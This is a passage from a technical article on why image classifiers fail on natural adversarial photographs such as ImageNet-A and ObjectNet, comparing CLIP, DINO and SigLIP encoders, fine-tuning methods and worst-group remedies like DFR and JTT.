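Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better model designs were more promising than more data. Pre-training on ten times as many labelled pictures had added only 9.24 points to accuracy on ImageNet-A, and pre-training on Places365, a large collection of scenes, had lowered accuracy to 1.56%. CLIP's later results weakened that conclusion. An ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 scores 9.64% on ImageNet-A, while the CLIP version of the same design scores 29.71%, even though the CLIP version is 16 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet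 pictures.

Design and size matter even when the training data is the same. OpenAI trained all three CLIP models below on the same 400 million pictures. The number in each model's name is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides a picture into. The figures for ViT-B/16 come from *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025).

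| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 59.75% | 29.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 71.28% |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have the same number of layers, but ViT-B/16 divides the image into four times as many patches, which is the main difference between them. Small objects probably explain part of its 20-point lead. An object 26 pixels wide can fit inside a single ViT-B/32 patch, along with some background, but covers parts of several ViT-B/16 patches.

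Higher resolution has a similar effect. In Bolya and colleagues' comparison, raising the input resolution of the encoder EVA-CLIP-18B from 224 by 224 pixels to 336 by 336 improves its accuracy by 0.1 points on ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A.

### Effective robustness

A classifier can improve on unusual photographs simply because it has become better at classifying photographs in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate this from a specific improvement under distribution shift:

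effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many standard classifiers. Such a curve is useful because accuracy on shifted tests often rises predictably with accuracy on ordinary tests, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line*.

Five ImageNet-trained classifiers that Taesiri and colleagues tested can serve as a small example, with CLIP for comparison.

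| Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 14.23% | 1.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 27.59% | 1.37% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 28.32% | 2.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 36.18% | 0.21% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 30.89% | 9.64% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 66.32% | 71.28% |

A straight line through the first five classifiers predicts that a classifier with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy will score about 33% on ObjectNet. CLIP scores 66%, so its effective robustness on ObjectNet is about 33 points. ViT-B/32 scores slightly below the line. Five classifiers are far too few for a precise estimate, but CLIP's gap is much larger than the scatter among them.

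ImageNet-A is a poor choice for this calculation. Ordinary accuracy rises by almost 20 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but accuracy on ImageNet-A falls because the filter removed the images ResNet-50 could recognise. The fitted curve would depend more on how similar each classifier is to the filter model than on how good it is.

Effective robustness also depends on which test is treated as the ordinary one. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, which gives it an advantage over CLIP on ImageNet's test pictures. ImageNet accuracy therefore overstates how good ResNet-50 is as a general classifier, and this explains part of the gap between the two models on ObjectNet. CLIP's advantage is still real, since users care about accuracy on the pictures they take, but its cause is harder to identify.

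### Data, captions and training methods

CLIP trains on more pictures from more varied sources than an ordinary classifier, learns from captions instead of category labels, and uses a contrastive loss that requires it to match each picture with its own caption. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, recovered the original captions of part of ImageNet and trained a CLIP-style network on the captioned pictures. It was no more robust than ordinary classifiers with similar accuracy, so captions and the contrastive loss were not enough to produce CLIP's robustness. They concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training pictures.

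According to Fatima and colleagues' summary, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2023) similarly found that a model's reliance on shortcut features depends more on its training data than on how it was trained.

Encoders trained without captions provide further support. *DINOv2* (2023) presents an encoder trained on about 145 million pictures and no text. With a simple classifier fitted on top, it scored higher on ImageNet-A than OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned pictures and scored 63.8%. It did worse than OpenCLIP on drawings and sketches. The 300-million-weight version of its successor, described in *DINOv3* (2025), scores 74.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 74.9% and 75.0% for two caption-trained encoders of that size.

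Training on more images doesn't guarantee better accuracy on natural adversarial examples. SigLIP-B/16 was trained on ten billion captioned images, 25 times as many as CLIP ViT-B/16, and is about eight points more accurate than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet. But on ImageNet-A, SigLIP scores 45.1%, while CLIP scores 50.0%. SigLIP 2, a successor of the same model size trained on the same number of images, scores 55.0%.

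The training method also matters when the training images stay the same. *DINOv2* reports ImageNet-A scores for two encoders trained on ImageNet without labels: 23.9% for DINO and 10.2% for MAE, which used a larger network. DINO also used smaller patches (8 pixels instead of 14), so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

In a more controlled test, Bolya and colleagues fixed the training set at 2.3 billion captioned pictures, kept computation about the same, and changed the training recipe one step at a time. They tracked ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy over six tests, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

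| Change | ImageNet (points) | Average of six tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many pictures per batch | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| New optimiser and higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final training stage at higher resolution | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Better encoding of patch positions | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| New way of combining the patches | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Together, these five changes added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 points on the average. Heavier augmentation added another 0.7 points to the average and 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Diverse data therefore can't be the only cause of robustness, but these gains are small compared with the 33-point gap between CLIP and the ImageNet-trained classifiers.

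Bolya and colleagues attribute the gain from larger batches to hard negatives. In contrastive training, the wrong captions for a picture are the captions of the other pictures in the batch. If one caption in 50,000 is a close but wrong match for a given picture, a batch of about 32,000 has a roughly 48% chance of containing at least one, and a batch twice as large has a 73% chance. But doubling the batch also doubled the number of pictures the network processed, from 12 to 24 billion counting repeats, so hard negatives may not explain the whole gain.

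A small encoder can also learn from a larger one. Seed-ViT, which has 532 million weights, first learned to predict a larger CLIP-style encoder's features for image patches hidden from it. It then trained on captioned images at their original proportions. It scores within two points of EVA-CLIP-18B on ImageNet-A with about a thirtieth of the weights. ByteDance Seed's comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the larger encoder, the data or the handling of resolution.

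### Overlap with the test pictures

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, so some may also be in the web data used to train newer encoders. An encoder that has seen a photograph with its caption might recall the caption instead of recognising the object. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a similar problem with ImageNet-O, whose pictures overlap with ImageNet-21K. The improvement they saw after pre-training on ImageNet-21K is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

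A little overlap between the training data and the test set would not change the results much. An encoder that scores 70% on new pictures would score 73% (10% + 0.9 × 70%) if it had memorised a random tenth of the test set. To rise from 30% to 90% through memorisation alone, an encoder would have to memorise about 86% of the test pictures.

ObjectNet offers a partial check because people took its photographs specially for the test, so they are less likely to appear on the web with useful captions. On ObjectNet, the largest Perception Encoder scores 88.2%, and CLIP leads ResNet-50 by about 30 points. Overlap between training and test images therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the rise on ImageNet-A. It could still matter when comparing the best encoders, which now differ by only a point or two.

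### How fine-tuning affects robustness

Developers often fine-tune a general encoder on pictures from their own task, which can reduce its robustness. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in several ways. The table shows its accuracy after each, including an average over ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and three other distribution-shift tests.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Average of five shifted tests |
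|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 37.8% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Last layer first, then all layers (LP-FT) | 81.7% | 47.6% | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Category names as captions (FLYP) | 82.2% | 48.4% | 54.8% | 59.5% |
| FLYP plus general captioned pictures (ARF) | 82.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% | 61.3% |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 54.9% | 56.9% | 63.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP 13 points more accurate on ImageNet and 12 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on ImageNet once again rewards shortcuts that work on its images. If most of ImageNet's shovels appear in snow, a network that relies more on snow to recognize them will do better on ImageNet and worse on a shovel in a garage.

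CLIP ViT-B/32 lost almost 60% of its correct answers on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning on perturbed pictures, while Suzuki and colleagues' network lost about 24% after fine-tuning without perturbations. The networks and methods differed, but the comparison suggests that both the fine-tuning and the perturbations reduced accuracy.

DiVE is Suzuki and colleagues' own method. It fine-tunes on ImageNet while also processing a separate set of captioned pictures, and for each picture and caption it computes a difference vector:

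difference vector = new embedding − original embedding

One extra loss pushes the vectors by which the embeddings move towards their running average, and another pushes each picture's vector towards its caption's. If two embeddings *a* and *b* both move by the same vector *v*, their difference is still *a* − *b*. The embeddings can therefore shift to suit the new task while keeping their relative positions.

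DiVE scores higher on ImageNet-A than CLIP did before fine-tuning, so greater accuracy on the target task doesn't have to reduce robustness. But the choice of encoder can matter more. The Perception Encoder of about the same size scores 62.4% on ImageNet-A without fine-tuning on ImageNet, although it learned from the largest version.

Suzuki and colleagues also describe a simpler remedy, which is to average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. Alternatively, developers can leave the encoder unchanged and train only the parts that use its embeddings. *DINOv3* does this for object detection. Its detector scores 36.8 points for effective robustness on COCO-O, a version of COCO with six kinds of distribution shift, while the other three systems compared score 34.3 to 34.7. But the DINOv3 encoder is also much larger than theirs, so freezing it may not explain the higher score.

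### Remedies for known shortcuts

If developers know which shortcut a network uses, they can divide the training pictures into groups and watch the group with the worst results. In the made-up set of cows and camels, the groups would be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Fatima and colleagues describe a method by Sagawa and others that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

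minimise over θ the largest value, over all groups *g*, of [ average loss in *g* ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. A network that relies on the ground has a much lower average loss than an untrained one. But its loss on cows on sand is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, while the untrained network's is only 0.69. Judged by its worst group, the network that uses the ground is worse than one that has learned nothing.

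The method needs strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training pictures too closely. Otherwise, a large network can memorise the 100 exceptions and reach a low loss in every group without learning what a cow looks like. Somebody also has to identify the groups in advance, which is difficult for a collection like ImageNet-A, where nearly every picture may have a different problem.

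Fatima and colleagues tested two other remedies on their composite pictures. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) fine-tunes a network, then retrains only its last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The last layer sets how much each feature counts towards each category, so retraining it can reduce the weight of the ground and increase that of the animal. Retraining the last layer can't add a feature the earlier layers never learned.

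Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels. It trains a network once, finds the training pictures the network still gets wrong, and trains again with extra copies of them. This is close to hard example mining, applied to a classifier.

The researchers used 400 training pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Of these, 320 were easy, with a large or medium-sized object on its own background. Another 40 were of medium difficulty, and the remaining 40 were hard, with a small or medium-sized object on a random background. The last row of the table is calculated from the researchers' more detailed results.

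| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.39% | 48.50% | 16.54% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.84% | 66.67% | 57.56% |
| JTT | 60.90% | 53.09% | 46.49% |
| DFR | 72.47% | 65.65% | 59.79% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with equal groups | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave by far the largest gain on the hard pictures, about 41 points. DFR added two more points there and lost two on the easy ones. JTT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every column. The researchers suggest that the repeated pictures made the training data harder to learn.

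Fine-tuning the whole network on equal numbers from every group did better than DFR in all three columns. This suggests that the earlier layers also benefited from training on small objects and misleading backgrounds. DFR worked best when the first round of training lasted 20 epochs and got worse with more, while the fine-tuned network itself kept improving.

Object size still affected the network's score when the groups were equal. The network scored 77.19% on large objects in the centre of their own backgrounds and about 54.5% on small objects on random backgrounds. Some of that difference may be unavoidable, because shrinking an object removes detail.

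Developers can also adapt a network to each new picture. MEMO makes 16 altered copies of the picture, adjusts the network so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident, and then classifies the original. Taesiri and colleagues replaced MEMO's usual alterations with random enlarged crops, which made ResNet-50 more accurate on several test sets. However, simply combining predictions from enlarged crops lowered accuracy on drawings and sketches.

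### Training on collected failures

The most direct remedy would be to train a network on the photographs it gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of the pictures in ImageNet-A and testing it on the other 20%. Its accuracy was below 2%, compared with 2.17% for the original network on the full set. The right label was among its top five answers less than 5% of the time.

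This seems to conflict with the success of hard negative mining in detectors. Sung's detector improved its precision with about 6,000 mined non-faces, and 80% of ImageNet-A is also 6,000 pictures, so the number of pictures alone doesn't explain the difference. But all of Sung's examples helped with one decision, whether a window contains a face, while the ImageNet-A pictures cover 200 categories, with an average of only 30 training pictures each. There are 39,800 (200 × 199) ways to mistake one of these categories for another. Even if every training picture showed a different mistake, the set would cover only about 15% of them.

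The pictures are also unusually varied, partly because any one confusion could appear only a limited number of times. Zhu and colleagues sorted the causes of failure into seven patterns, including blurred pictures, animals behind the bars of a cage, and strong edges elsewhere in the scene that distract the network. A network that learns to ignore cage bars won't necessarily classify blurred pictures more accurately.

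Fatima and colleagues' results support the idea that variety matters. Their network had 40 hard pictures per category, not many more than 30, yet its accuracy on new hard pictures rose by 41 points. They had made every hard picture by pasting a rather small object onto an unrelated background, so what the network learned from some of the pictures could apply to all of them. It also had 40,000 hard pictures to learn from in total, across 1,000 categories.

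Another possible explanation is that ResNet-50's features lack the information needed. The cropping experiments suggest this is true of most of ImageNet-A, but ResNet-50 did recognise about a quarter of the objects after cropping and enlargement. In principle, fine-tuning could have recovered some of these by teaching the network to ignore backgrounds. It didn't, which suggests that 6,000 varied pictures were too few even for that.

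GPT-4o's gain from fine-tuning on NaturalBench fits this explanation, because the model usually had some information about the right answer already and fine-tuning had less to add.

Fine-tuning only on failures may also do harm because it leaves out ordinary pictures. In ImageNet-A, familiar cues often point to the wrong answer, so a network could learn to rely less on cues that usually help. Developers of detectors avoid this by keeping the positives and often some easy negatives in the training set. Fatima and colleagues also included 320 easy pictures per category, and accuracy on easy pictures rose. But JTT kept the ordinary pictures too and still did worse, so including them is not enough if training weights the errors too heavily.

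Hendrycks and colleagues' test was also stricter than the usual test of a detector trained with hard negative mining. Every picture in their held-out 20% had fooled two ResNet-50 classifiers, whereas developers normally test a detector on photographs not selected for difficulty. A network could have improved somewhat on ordinary photographs of dragonflies without correctly classifying any of the held-out pictures.

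A fairer experiment would train two networks on ImageNet, one with the 6,000 failures added and the other with 6,000 random photographs from the same websites. Testing both on unfiltered photographs, and on failures collected with a different filter model, would show whether a network learns anything from the failures that it could not learn from ordinary photographs.
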